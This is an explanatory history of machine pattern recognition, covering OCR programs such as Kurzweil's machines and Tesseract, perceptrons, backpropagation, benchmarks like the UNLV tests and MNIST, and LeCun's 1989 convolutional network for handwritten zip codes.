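# From Optical Character Recognition to Large Language Models: The Pace of AI Progress Since the 1980s

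## What machine pattern recognition is and how its progress is measured

Pattern recognition is the task of assigning an input, such as an image or a sound, to a category or to a string of symbols. Banks use it to read handwritten amounts on cheques, and phones use it to turn speech into text. One of its oldest branches, optical character recognition (OCR), turns an image of text into characters that a computer can store and search. Between 1980 and 2026, machines went from reading clean print to holding conversations. Whether that is fast depends on how we measure progress and what we compare it with.

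### Telling a c from an e

A scanner divides a page into a fine grid and records how dark each square, or pixel, is. In the simplest case every pixel is either black or white. Here are a c, an e, and the same e printed one row lower, each on a grid of 35 pixels:

```
    c             e          e, one row lower

. # # # .     . # # # .      . . . . .
# . . . #     # . . . #      . # # # .
# . . . .     # # # # #      # . . . #
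# . . . .     # . . . .      # # # # #
# . . . #     # . . . #      # . . . .
. # # # .     . # # # .      # . . . #
. . . . .     . . . . .      . # # # .
```

The c and the e differ only in the four pixels of the e's crossbar. An obvious program would store one picture of each letter, count the pixels that don't match, and choose the letter with the fewest mismatches. It identifies the first two grids correctly but mistakes the lowered e for a c, because that grid differs from the stored e in 24 pixels and from the stored c in 22. Storing every possible picture is impractical, because 35 black-or-white pixels can form about 34 billion different images, and real scans use much finer grids.

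Real pages are also damaged. Rice, Jenkins and Nartker (1995), in *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*, found that broken and touching characters were a very common source of error in every kind of document they tested. If the crossbar of an "e" fails to print, the letter looks much like a "c". *OCR4all* (2019), which describes a free program for reading historical books, lists "e" read as "c" among the five most frequent errors in a sample of about 240. Look-alike characters are still a problem. Khan, Ab Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters*, tested three current OCR programs and attributed 41.2% of all failures to such characters. The programs often read a lowercase "o" as "e", "a" or "c".

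### Written rules and learned weights

One way to build a recognizer is for a programmer to pick features, which are measured properties of the input such as a stroke, an edge or a closed loop, and write rules about them. An e has a closed loop and a c does not, wherever the letter sits on the grid, so a rule about loops works for the lowered e. The rule fails when an e's loop is broken or a c's gap has filled with ink, and the programmer has to add a rule for each case. People can read and repair such rules and need few examples to write them, but they have to foresee every exception in every typeface.

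The alternative is to let a program find its own rule from labelled examples, which are images paired with the right answer. For the grids above, a very small program of this kind could give each of the 35 pixels a number, called a weight, that starts at zero. To classify an image, the program adds up the weights of its black pixels and answers e if the total is above zero and c otherwise. When the answer is wrong, the program adds 1 to the weight of every black pixel if the image was an e, or subtracts 1 from each if it was a c.

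The e comes first. Its total is 0, so the program wrongly answers c, and the weights of the e's 16 black pixels go up to 1. The c comes next. All 12 of its black pixels are also black in the e, so its total is 12, the program wrongly answers e, and those 12 weights drop back to 0. The four crossbar pixels now each have a weight of 1, and all other pixels have a weight of 0. With these weights, the program gets both letters right without anyone having written a rule about crossbars.

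The learner still recognizes letters poorly. A c printed one row lower has a black pixel where the right-hand end of the e's crossbar used to be, so it scores 1 and is classified as an e. The usual remedy is to train on more examples, in more positions and typefaces. Frank Rosenblatt devised this kind of learner at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957 and named it the perceptron.

For decades most working systems mixed the two approaches: people designed the features, and a learning procedure set the weights on them.

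### Neural networks and backpropagation

A perceptron cannot learn some tasks, no matter how many examples it is given. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two pixels is black. Each black pixel on its own must then push the total above zero, so two black pixels together push it even higher, when the answer should be "no". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this and other limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

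A neural network overcomes this limit by stacking simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a curve that levels off at both ends. The result becomes an input to the next layer. One unit might come to respond to a horizontal stroke in the upper half of the grid and another to a gap on the right, while a unit in the next layer combines the two. If 35 pixels feed ten units, and those ten feed two outputs, one for c and one for e, the network has 370 weights.

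The perceptron's correction rule gives no guidance on most of these, because the labels give a right answer for the outputs and none for the units in the middle. Backpropagation fills that hole. The computer runs an image through the network, compares the outputs with the label, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error. It then works out, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Take a weight *w* that feeds a middle unit with output *h*, which in turn feeds an output *y*. Calculus gives the effect of *w* as a product of three slopes:

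effect of *w* on error = (effect of *y* on error) × (effect of *h* on *y*) × (effect of *w* on *h*)

Where a middle unit feeds several outputs, the computer adds the products together. It calculates the slopes nearest the output first and reuses them as it works back towards the pixels, so correcting all the weights takes only about twice as much computation as running the image through the network. The computer then changes each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the error and moves on to the next image. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times.

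Seppo Linnainmaa published the modern form of the calculation in a 1970 master's thesis, as a way to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1982, and David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized that use in 1986, sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis.

### Training sets, test sets and benchmarks

A program that stored every labelled image would score perfectly on those images and fail on nearly all others. Researchers therefore split their examples into a training set, which they use to set the weights, and a test set, which they use only to score the program. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that "anything goes" on the training set. A benchmark is a fixed test set and scoring rule that a research community adopts so that it can compare results from different years and laboratories.

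The usual score for text is the character error rate. Rice and colleagues counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, and compared that with the number of characters in the correct text. If a program reads "modern cheese" as "modem cheese", an editor must change one letter and insert another, which makes two errors in 13 characters, or about 15%. The word error rate is the same measure counted in words, which here is one in two, or 50%. *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014) puts typical accuracy on machine print at over 99%, but on technical pages like those in one of the annual OCR tests, which averaged nearly 1,800 characters, 99% accuracy would still leave about 18 errors a page.

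An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test set, as researchers found early on. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the capital letters and ten digits, scanned the 1,800 characters at 12 by 12 pixels, and stored them on punched cards. Woody Bledsoe and a colleague, Browning, had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method of reading hand-printed characters, but *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that the same method got 19.6% on the new cards. Bledsoe asked for the cards and tried again, training on characters from 40 of the writers and testing on those from the other ten. This may have been the first time anyone split data this way. Highleyman then offered copies to anyone who would pay the postage, while warning that his data was an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". The machine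 learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) collects the results that followed.

| Method | Error rate on Highleyman's 36 letters and digits |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 97% |
| Bledsoe's method | about 60% |
| Copying the label of the most similar training image | 47.5% |
| Chow's statistical method | 41.7% |
| Munson, Duda and Hart: 84 hand-designed edge features, learned weights | 31.7% |
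| People, in an informal trial | 15.7% |

On the same handwriting, the error rate of Munson, Duda and Hart's method fell from 31.7% with 36 possible characters to 12% with only the ten digits. People misread almost one character in six, so no program could fairly be expected to get near zero. Bledsoe thought the real problem was a shortage of data, and that good performance might require 1,000 alphabets.

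Reported accuracy still depends heavily on the test material. Khan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97–98% on clean documents for Tesseract, a widely used free OCR program. In their own test, on random strings in ten typefaces, it averaged 88.7%, probably in part because random strings remove the help that ordinary words give. (The test was small, probably with about 38 characters per typeface, since the scores move in steps of one thirty-eighth.) When Rice and colleagues scanned their English pages at 200 dots per inch instead of 300, errors rose by 50 to 75%, depending on the type of document. In most of their samples, the worst fifth of the pages held 50 to 60% of the errors, so anyone who dropped those pages without saying so could have halved the reported error rate without improving the software.

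In an essay also called *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt reports that image-recognition methods that rank high on one dataset tend to rank high on others, even though their accuracy figures differ. This is a good reason to treat falling error rates on one benchmark as evidence of progress, and to distrust a comparison between a 5% error rate on speech and a 5% error rate on photographs.

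Benchmarks become less useful over time for two reasons. Researchers who test hundreds of variants on the same test set and keep the best are, in effect, training on it, as Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned in their 1973 textbook. Benchmarks also become too easy. MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits from the 1990s, was hard for most methods when it appeared. By the time of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), even simple models scored over 95% on it, and researchers used it mainly to check that their code worked. When scores on an old benchmark stop rising, it may only mean that there were no errors left to remove. After comparing OCR systems, the US Census Bureau and the standards institute NIST advised buyers to ignore the published scores and test any system on their own data.

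### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It measures the input to training, while error rates measure the resulting performance. In a plain layered network, each weight requires about two operations per image in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more in backpropagation. Training a network with 10,000 weights on 60,000 images, using each image 20 times, therefore requires roughly 6 × 10,000 × 60,000 × 20, or 72 billion operations.

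According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, a state-of-the-art machine for this research at Bell Labs in 1995 performed about 5 million operations a second. At that speed, the training run would take four hours. With a million weights, it would take more than two weeks, and trying a different design would mean waiting two weeks again.

### The state of the art around 1980

By 1980 reading machines had a long history. In the 1910s Edmund Fournier d'Albe built the optophone, a handheld scanner that turned printed letters into tones for blind readers, and in 1929 Gustav Tauschek built a machine that compared characters with stored templates. *Reader's Digest* installed a reader in 1954 to convert typed sales reports into punched cards, and a mail-sorting machine was built for the US Post Office in 1965. Early systems handled one typeface at a time, and in 1968 type designers released two typefaces,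 OCR-A and OCR-B, designed to be easy for machines to read. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that read aloud text in almost any printed typeface, and it started selling a commercial version two years later. Research on learning machines had fared worse. After Minsky and Papert's book, American and British agencies cut funding for neural networks in one of the slumps that researchers call AI winters. By 1980 hardly anyone still used Highleyman's cards.

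Six episodes lead from there to the present:

- **1980s and 1990s:** commercial software learns to read ordinary printed pages.
- **1989:** a neural network reads handwritten zip codes from the US mail.
- **1980s to 2010s:** speech transcription moves from statistical models to neural networks.
- **2012:** a neural network beats its rivals by a wide margin at naming objects in photographs.
- **1980s to 2020s:** text prediction grows from counting words into large language models, networks with billions of weights that produce text.
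- **2020s:** language models turn back to handwriting and read it.

The pace of AI progress looks different depending on whether it is compared with a research career, human history, or biological evolution. Someone who began a doctorate in 1980 would be about 70 in 2026. Writing goes back roughly 5,000 years. Evolution took more than 500 million years to get from the first eyes to an animal that reads.

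## Reading printed text in the 1980s and 1990s

In the early 1970s a typical reading machine could handle only one or two typefaces. Ray Kurzweil founded a company in 1974 to write an "omni-font" program, one that could read any typeface. By his account in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the program worked before the end of the year, and he then had to find a use for it. A blind man sitting next to him on a flight said his only real handicap was being unable to read ordinary print. The company built a flatbed scanner and a speech synthesizer for the program, and in January 1976 it announced a machine that read books and magazines aloud. AccessWorld's *The Man and the Machine*, an interview with Kurzweil, gives the machine's price as $30,000 to $50,000 and its memory as 64,000 bytes. That is about a sixteenth of the memory needed to store one letter-size page scanned in black and white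 at 300 dots per inch.

### Any typeface, after training

The 1978 commercial version, the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine, recognized letters by their general shape. Kurzweil told the New York Times News Service that a capital A in any typeface has a hole near the top, a crossbar, and an opening at the bottom (Campbell, 1984).

In practice the machine could read any typeface an operator had taught it. Thaller (1983), in *Historical Software Issue 8*, describes a May 1982 test in Hamburg on about a dozen typefaces from editions of historical sources. After six lines of training on German parliamentary records from 1848–49, the machine recognized 70% of the characters. On a cleaner edition, it recognized 100% of the characters in a sample after an hour of training. But Thaller could not get it to handle "n" and "u" properly where the thin line between the two uprights had not printed. People who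 used the machine for production work said it took at least two weeks to learn.

Other machines achieved high accuracy by reading very few typefaces. Ray Smith, who started the OCR program Tesseract at Hewlett-Packard (HP), recalls a London trade show in late 1984 where a company called Dest offered a scanner that was more than 99.5% accurate but read only eight typewriter fonts (*Motivation and History of the Tesseract OCR Engine*, 2016). He concluded that an OCR program should at least be able to read its maker's own sales literature.

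Prices fell quickly. Kurzweil's 1984 model cost $35,000, a third of the 1983 price. By 1989 OCR was sold for personal computers. A product survey for a mailing list of humanities scholars, *optical scanners* (Hubbard, 1989), lists a Macintosh program called TextPert at $995 and an add-on circuit board called TrueScan at $2,495 or more, though buyers also needed a computer and a scanner. In 1997 OmniPage Pro 7, from the Californian company Caere, had a street price of $499 (Wong, 1997, *OmniPage Pro 7*).

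It was harder for buyers to find out how accurate these products were. Hubbard cites a *PC Magazine* report that picked the Kurzweil 5000 as the best of its group, with 99.4% accuracy on Times Roman. Another scholar tried the same model on part of a page from *PC Week* and got gibberish after five minutes, while TrueScan read it without a mistake. Staff at Oxford, which had run Kurzweil machines for almost nine years, advised against leaving one unattended. Hockey and Brown's *optical scanning, cont* (1989) lists m, rn, i, l, f and S as characters that gave their current model trouble, and adds that "the list is endless".

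The alternative was to pay a typist. Brown cites a report that one typing firm guaranteed no more than one error in 25,000 characters, or about one every 12 pages of 2,000 characters. An OCR program with 99% accuracy makes 250 errors in the same amount of text, or 20 per page. If each error falls in a different word, about one word in 17 is wrong. Byrne (1999) recalls in *Top-notch accuracy makes OCR software package a must-have* that early OCR made so many errors that retyping a document was often easier than scanning and correcting it.

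### How Tesseract read a page

Smith began Tesseract as a doctoral project at HP's laboratory in Bristol in 1984 or 1985 (his accounts differ). HP hoped to sell it with its scanners and kept the work secret. At the end of 1990 the scanner division decided against making it a product, partly because it was hard to adapt to other languages. A year later the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that HP had teamed up with Caere, whose OmniPage software would use technology in HP's new scanner. The Bristol laboratory kept developing Tesseract until the end of 1994. Smith later published the design, first in *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* and then at greater length in *History of the Tesseract OCR Engine*.

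To find the lines of text, the program first traces the outline of every connected patch of ink, which Smith calls a blob. An "i" produces two blobs, and two touching letters produce one. The program sets aside the smallest blobs, which are mostly punctuation, dots and specks. It assigns the rest to lines in order of horizontal position, tracking the slope so that it can read a crooked scan without rotating the image, which would lose detail. It then fits a curve along the bottom of each line, puts the small blobs back, and merges blobs that sit mostly above one another, which joins the dot of an "i" to its stem.

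On a typewritten page every character has the same width, so the OCR program splits words into characters by cutting at regular intervals. Typeset text is harder because some gaps inside a word are as wide as the spaces between words. When a gap is ambiguous, the program decides whether it separates two words only after trying to read the words on either side.

Tesseract first tries to read each blob in a word as one character. If the result is poor, it cuts the blob with the lowest confidence score where the outline bends inwards, such as where an "r" touches an "m". It undoes any cut that doesn't raise the score. When it runs out of cuts, it tries joining neighbouring pieces, starting with the most promising combinations, to repair letters that printed in two parts. Smith added this search in about 1989 and reports that Tesseract was then well ahead of commercial programs on broken characters.

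**Matching outlines to prototypes.** The program cuts the outline of an unknown character into 50 to 100 short pieces of equal length and records the position and direction of each. It compares them with prototypes, which are sets of 10 to 20 longer segments that it built during training. It looks for the nearest prototype segment to each piece of the unknown character, and also for the nearest piece of the unknown character to each prototype segment:

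distance = (sum of squared distances from unknown to prototype + sum of squared distances from prototype to unknown) ÷ number of pieces

The c and e from the previous section show why the program has to match letters in both directions. Suppose each black pixel is one piece and the unknown letter is a c. All 12 of its pixels coincide with pixels of the e, so the first sum is zero for both letters and the program can't choose between them. In the other direction, the four crossbar pixels of the e don't coincide with any pixel of the c. Their squared distances to the nearest pixel of the c are 1, 4, 2 and 1, so the second sum is 8 for the e and zero for the c.

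**Checking against a dictionary.** For each way of dividing a word, the program finds the best-matching common word, dictionary word, number and string of capital or lowercase letters, along with the string that fits the shapes best regardless of meaning. It multiplies each candidate's distance by a constant for its category and picks the lowest result. For example, if "thc" has a distance of 10 and "the" 11, and the constant is 1.2 for an arbitrary string and 1.0 for a dictionary word, "thc" scores 12 and "the" scores 11, so the program picks "the".

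Candidate readings of a word can also differ in length, as "modem" and "modern" do. Tesseract therefore weights each character's distance by the length of its outline before adding the distances together. Both readings cover the same ink, so the shorter one gains no advantage from having fewer letters.

A classifier designed to handle every typeface is less accurate on any particular one. Tesseract therefore uses the words it has recognized confidently to train a second classifier on the page's typeface. This classifier starts recognizing a character after three examples, so the word "infinity" is enough for the letter "i". It may learn too late to help at the top of the page, so Tesseract makes a second pass and retries the words it read badly. On a long enough document, adaptation typically removed 30 to 60% of the errors.

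### Why strokes and loops gave way to fragments

The first version of Tesseract recognized letters by features a person might name, such as a stick on the left and a loop at the bottom. Psychological studies had suggested that people recognize letters this way. To find the strokes, the program thinned each character to a single-line skeleton, roughly the path a pen would have taken. But printed letters aren't drawn with a pen, and their serifs left stray branches on the skeleton.

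Smith then took strokes and loops directly from the outline, but these features failed on damaged print, as rules about loops tend to do. A small break or blot in an "o" completely changed the program's description of the letter.

Smith's solution was to make the features smaller, in stages that he named microfeatures, nanofeatures and picofeatures. A break in an "o" disturbs only a few of its 50 to 100 fragments, and the rest still match. Because the method could recognize damaged characters, Smith could train it on clean ones alone. He used only 60,160 characters, while a rival company, Calera, used more than a million.

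Early versions calculated the probability of each small fragment separately and multiplied the results, which is valid only if the fragments vary independently, but fragments of the same stroke vary together. If a typeface had a slightly higher crossbar, every fragment of that crossbar was out of place, and the program penalized the letter many times for one difference. Smith replaced the probabilities with plain distances, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

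Small fragments also required far more computation. Smith estimated that comparing every fragment on a page with every prototype in 32 fonts would take 38 billion distance calculations. Even at one calculation per clock tick, his 25-megahertz computer would have needed 25 minutes a page. He added a quick first stage that counted, for each character, how many fragments had a similar counterpart in a similar place. Only the characters with the highest counts went on to the full comparison. Tesseract was still about ten times slower than commercial programs of the mid-1990s.

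In *Omnidocument technologies*, Bokser (1992) also warns that handcrafted features tend to break down on noisy images, and describes how Calera's program instead reduced each character to a blurred grey image. The Hungarian program Recognita kept handcrafted features, and Marosi and Kovacs (1989) explain in *Developing A General Purpose Optical Character Recognition System* that it sorted characters through a tree of questions about their geometry. Smith remembers Recognita as very fast, but with accuracy that dropped sharply on poor print.

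### The UNLV tests

The University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), tested OCR programs every year from 1992 to 1996, which gave buyers a reliable comparison. The US Department of Energy paid for the work because it planned to turn its paper documents into searchable text. Rice and colleagues ran the tests, which grew from 132 pages and six programs in 1992 to more than 1,500 pages and eight programs in 1995. For the 1995 test, four typists independently entered the correct text of each page, and the team reconciled the four versions. Every program then read the same images without human help.

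Three programs led in 1995: Caere's, one from Xerox Imaging Systems (XIS), and Tesseract, which HP had submitted as a research prototype. Rice and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy among them, except that Tesseract did worse on low-resolution faxes. These were Tesseract's results on the main English samples, as Smith later gave them:

| Type of page | Character error rate | Errors per 2,000 characters | Words misread, leaving out very common ones |
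|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 1.31% | 26 | 3.06% |
| Business letters | 1.86% | 37 | 4.27% |
| Magazines | 2.26% | 45 | 5.01% |
| Scientific and technical documents | 2.48% | 50 | 5.13% |

One of the best programs in the world thus fell short of 99% accuracy on all four samples. The programs did mark characters they had identified with low confidence. An editor who checked 0.5% of the text, or 10 marked characters on a 2,000-character page, could fix 20 to 45% of the errors.

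Most pages had far fewer errors than these averages, because so many of the errors were on the worst fifth of pages. Among the scientific documents, that fifth had 70 to 80% of the errors. If the share was 75% for Tesseract, and all pages were about the same length, its bad pages averaged roughly 185 errors per 2,000 characters and the others about 16. The errors had different causes, and fixing one did little for the others. Letters had creases and decorative letterheads, magazines had text on shaded backgrounds, and the scientific documents had tables and curved lines of type.

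Scores from different years aren't directly comparable, because the test pages changed. According to ExperVision's *Annual Test of OCR Accuracy by DOE & UNLV*, a web page by one of the competing vendors, the best score was 99.77% in 1992 and 98.14% in 1993, when the university used a different set of pages. The magazine pages allow a better comparison because they were in both the 1994 and 1995 tests. On those pages, the new programs from Caere and XIS made 27 to 28% fewer errors than the previous year's versions, while Recognita's made 6% more. At the rate Caere and XIS improved, errors would halve in a little over two years, but that estimate is based on one year's change at only two of the three companies.

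### Tesseract after 1995

HP had stopped work on Tesseract before the 1995 results came out, and the program lay unused for ten years. In that time, computers became about 20 times faster and had about 20 times as much memory. Commercial developers began combining the results of several recognition programs by voting, which raised accuracy but took much longer. HP released Tesseract's code to the public in late 2005, and Smith continued the work at Google. When he ran a new version on the 1995 test pages in about 2007, it made 7% fewer character errors overall than the 1995 version, with 18% fewer on scientific documents but 23% more on newspapers. Smith judged that the leading commercial programs had overtaken it.

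Until 2007 Tesseract read only English. Smith, Antonova and Lee (2009), in *Adapting the Tesseract Open Source OCR Engine for Multilingual OCR*, set out to make it possible to add a language with little more than a body of text. By 2013 results varied enormously:

| Language | Characters misread | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47% | 6.4% |
| Italian | 0.54% | 5.4% |
| Russian | 0.67% | 5.6% |
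| Simplified Chinese | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Hebrew | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Japanese | 4.3% | 18.7% |
| Vietnamese | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Hindi | 6.4% | 28.6% |
| Thai | 21.3% | 80.5% |

The character error rates don't count missing or extra spaces, so the 0.47% for English is not directly comparable with the 1995 results. Errors in page layout and in the reference texts inflate the word error rates, and the Thai rate is especially high because Thai doesn't put spaces between words.

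### Many small fixes

Smith thought English was the hardest language in which to match the best programs, because competitors had spent decades on its rare problems. It was easy to get 90% of characters right, but getting beyond 99% meant dealing with large initial capitals, curly and straight quotation marks, dashes and hyphens, footnote numbers, underlining, text printed over pictures, and typefaces in which a capital "I" looks like a lowercase "l". Each problem needed its own fix, which removed only a small share of the errors.

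Much of the work was testing. Smith's group began with 30 page images and progressed much faster once it had 400 pages and about 20 computers built from scrapped parts. Over the Christmas shutdown of 1992, the group used the idle machines to read each of the 400 pages at a wide range of darkness settings. Many of the resulting images were badly degraded, and the group fixed every crash that these images caused. Tesseract did not crash once in the 1995 UNLV test.

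In 2013 Smith summed up Tesseract's development as "Evolution, not Revolution", and the description suits printed OCR in general. No result in this period led most developers to change their method. Smith called matching small fragments to larger prototypes a breakthrough for Tesseract, but Caere equalled Tesseract's accuracy with a very different design that could read grey images directly. XIS may have done so with a descendant of Kurzweil's 1970s program, since Kurzweil wrote that Xerox still sold an updated version. The biggest change for buyers was the price, which fell from $35,000 for a machine in 1984 to about $1,000 for software by the end of the decade.

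Tesseract adopted neural networks late. By 2013 it had an add-on neural network called Cube, which did well on Arabic and Hindi. Smith found Cube's speed and accuracy disappointing on European languages, where the older method had benefited from years of fixes. A neural network became the main recognizer only in version 4, released in 2018. It read a whole line at a time without first cutting it into characters. Almost thirty years earlier, a neural network at Bell Labs had learned its own features from handwritten zip codes, in about the same year that Smith programmed Tesseract to piece together broken letters.

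## A neural network that reads handwritten zip codes, 1989

Handwritten digits vary more in shape than printed characters in one typeface, because no two people write a 4 or a 7 in quite the same way. In 1988 researchers at AT&T Bell Labs built a program to read the digits of handwritten zip codes. It thinned each digit to a skeleton, as the first version of Tesseract did with letters, and applied 18 hand-designed feature detectors. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, joined the laboratory that October. Within about a year he and his colleagues had replaced those detectors with ones that a neural network learned from the images. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) reported in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* that the new system did slightly better than the old one, even though they had built much less knowledge about digits into it.

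### One detector for every position

The small perceptron described earlier misread a lowered c as an e because its four useful weights were tied to fixed pixels. A better design applies one small detector at every position in the image. To tell the c from the e, the detector needs only four weights of 1. The program places it over four neighbouring pixels in a row, counts the black ones, and records a hit if all four are black. The detector fits in 14 places on the 35-pixel grid. The e's crossbar is five pixels long, so it produces two hits. The c never has more than three black pixels side by side, so it produces none. If the e moves down a row, the hits move down with it.

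This operation is a convolution, and the grid of results is a feature map. In a neural network, each of the 14 places has its own unit with four connections, 56 in total, but all the units share the same four weights. During training, the computer works out a correction for each connection as usual, then adds up the corrections for connections that share a weight.

The design came partly from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells in the cat's visual system that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small region, and "complex" cells that tolerate some change in the edge's position. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds into a neural network called the neocognitron. It alternated layers of repeated feature detectors with layers that blurred their exact positions, so it could recognize a pattern that had shifted. *Gradient-Based Learning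 Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) credits Fukushima with this arrangement but notes that no procedure such as backpropagation was then available to train all the layers together from labelled examples. Rumelhart's group later combined weight sharing with backpropagation on a toy problem, telling a T from a C, and LeCun's group applied the combination to real mail.

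### Counting the weights

Contractors for the US Postal Service found the zip code on each envelope and cut it into separate digits, which was a hard task in itself. The Bell Labs program then shrank each digit, typically about 40 by 60 pixels, to a grey image of 16 by 16. The network processed this image in four layers:

| Layer | Units | Connections | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 12 feature maps of 8 × 8 | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
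| Second: 12 feature maps of 4 × 4 | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third: 30 units | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output: one unit per digit | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

Each unit in the first layer takes its input from a 5 by 5 pixel patch, and the patches of neighbouring units are two pixels apart, so a feature map has half as many rows and columns as the image. The 64 units of a map share 25 weights, but each has its own adjustable threshold, which also counts as a weight. Twelve maps therefore need 12 × 25 shared weights and 768 thresholds, or 1,068 weights in all.

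Units in the second layer combine the simple features into larger ones, such as a corner or the end of a stroke. Each unit takes a 5-by-5 patch from each of eight of the twelve first-layer maps, for 200 inputs. The second layer's own twelve maps have 12 × 200 shared weights and 192 thresholds, for a total of 2,592 parameters.

Unlike the first two layers, the third layer and the output layer do not share weights. Each of the third layer's 30 units takes input from all 192 units of the second layer (30 × 192 weights and 30 thresholds), and each of the ten output units takes input from all 30 units of the third. The network's answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value.

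If every first-layer unit had been connected to all 256 pixels with its own weights, that layer alone would have needed 768 × 257, or 197,376 weights. Limiting each unit to a small patch cuts the number to 19,968, and sharing weights between units cuts it to 1,068, a 185-fold reduction overall. The reduction mattered because the group had only 7,291 training images. With 27 first-layer weights per image, a network could easily have fitted the quirks of those images and failed on new ones. Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic, though, because the computer still has to process every connection.

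### Three days of training

The digits came from mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The group trained the network on 7,291 of them and tested it on another 2,007. Training took 23 passes through the training set, or 167,693 image presentations, and lasted three days on a Sun workstation. This required roughly 65 billion operations, assuming about six per connection for each presentation.

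The trained network misread 10 of the training digits (0.14%) and 102 of the test digits (5.0%). LeCun and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with 40 middle units. It had 10,690 weights, slightly more than the convolutional network, but its test error was 8.1%. The convolutional network's lower error therefore probably came mostly from how its weights were arranged.

An error rate of 5% per digit is too high for sorting mail without checks. If errors were independent, 23% of five-digit zip codes would have at least one wrong digit. But the network could reject a digit when its two highest outputs were too close together. Rejecting 12.1% of the test digits lowered the error rate on the rest to 1%. The group chose the threshold on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation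 Network* (1989), reports the same 1% error with only about 9% of digits rejected.

Most of the remaining errors came from digits that had been badly separated from their neighbors, and some of the labels were wrong, so no recognizer could have avoided every error. Two people who later read the same test digits had an average error rate of 2.5%, about half the network's.

Running the trained network took far less computing than training it. It read 10 to 12 digits a second from a camera on a signal-processing chip in a personal computer, and most of that time was spent resizing the images.

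### The census contests of 1992 and 1994

The Bell Labs group could compare itself with others in 1992, when the US Census Bureau and NIST held a contest in reading isolated handwritten characters. Twenty-six organizations sent in results. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992), in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, list the error rates, and these are some of the scores on digits:

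| Entry | Error rate on digits |
|---|---|
| OCR Systems, a Pennsylvania company | 1.56% |
| A person, on the first 10,000 digits | 1.57% |
| AT&T, best of four entries | 3.16% |
| AEG, Germany | 3.43% |
| AT&T, network with local detectors | 3.67% |
| University of Bologna, rule-based features | 4.35% |
| Nestor, features from a neocognitron | 4.53% |
| Thinking Machines, stored templates | 4.89% |

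The person was Jon Geist of NIST, who chaired the organizing committee and typed about one answer a second. When people could take a second look at the hard digits, they did better and made fewer than half as many errors as the best machine.

Wilson (1992), in *Effectiveness of Feature and Classifier Algorithms in Character Recognition Systems*, compared 11 of the contest entries, not including the winner. Those that used neural networks, alone or with other methods, had error rates of 3.67 to 4.84%, and the others 4.35 to 5.07%. The two ranges overlapped, and each figure had a typical uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points. Entries that learned their features and entries with hand-written ones both reached low error rates. Wilson concluded that neural networks had not yet shown "a clear superiority" over conventional statistical methods. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded more broadly from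 the contest that "good people can make almost anything work."

The contest may have hidden real differences between methods, because many entrants trained on digits that were unlike the test digits. NIST had supplied training digits written by Census Bureau field workers, but the test digits came from high-school students, who were less careful and more often put a bar through their sevens. Kodak cut its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding barred sevens to its training set. NIST measured the effect with a simple classifier of its own:

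| Writers of the training digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A program trained on the census workers' digits had four times the error rate when it was given the students' digits instead. AT&T's local-detector network and the template method differed by only 1.2 points.

A second contest used answers about people's jobs from 1990 census forms. Of the 25 organizations that agreed to take part, only ten submitted results. *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues, 1994) called reading isolated characters "essentially a solved problem", but reading whole answers was not solved. The best system to meet the deadline got 39.7% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.5% for the Census Bureau's typists. The hardest step was probably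 cutting the writing into characters, and a better digit classifier would have done little to help with that.

### MNIST and LeNet-5

Because the two groups of writers differed, the Bell Labs researchers mixed the census workers' digits with the students' to create MNIST, short for "modified NIST", which became the most widely used dataset in the field. They made sure that no student's digits appeared in both the training set of 60,000 digits and the test set of 10,000. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in an image of 28 by 28.

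The group had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the other 50,000 in the NIST files and used them to check whether 25 years of testing on the same 10,000 digits had made published results unreliable. They found that the error rates were slightly off but the ranking of methods largely held.

LeCun and colleagues used MNIST in 1998 to compare their networks with other methods:

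| Method | Error rate on MNIST |
|---|---|
| One layer of weights | 12% |
| Comparison with the most similar training images | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, 300 middle units | 4.7% |
| LeNet-1: convolutional, about 2,600 weights | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1–1.4% |
| Tangent distance | 1.1% |
| LeNet-4: convolutional, about 17,000 weights | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5: convolutional, 60,000 weights | 0.95% |
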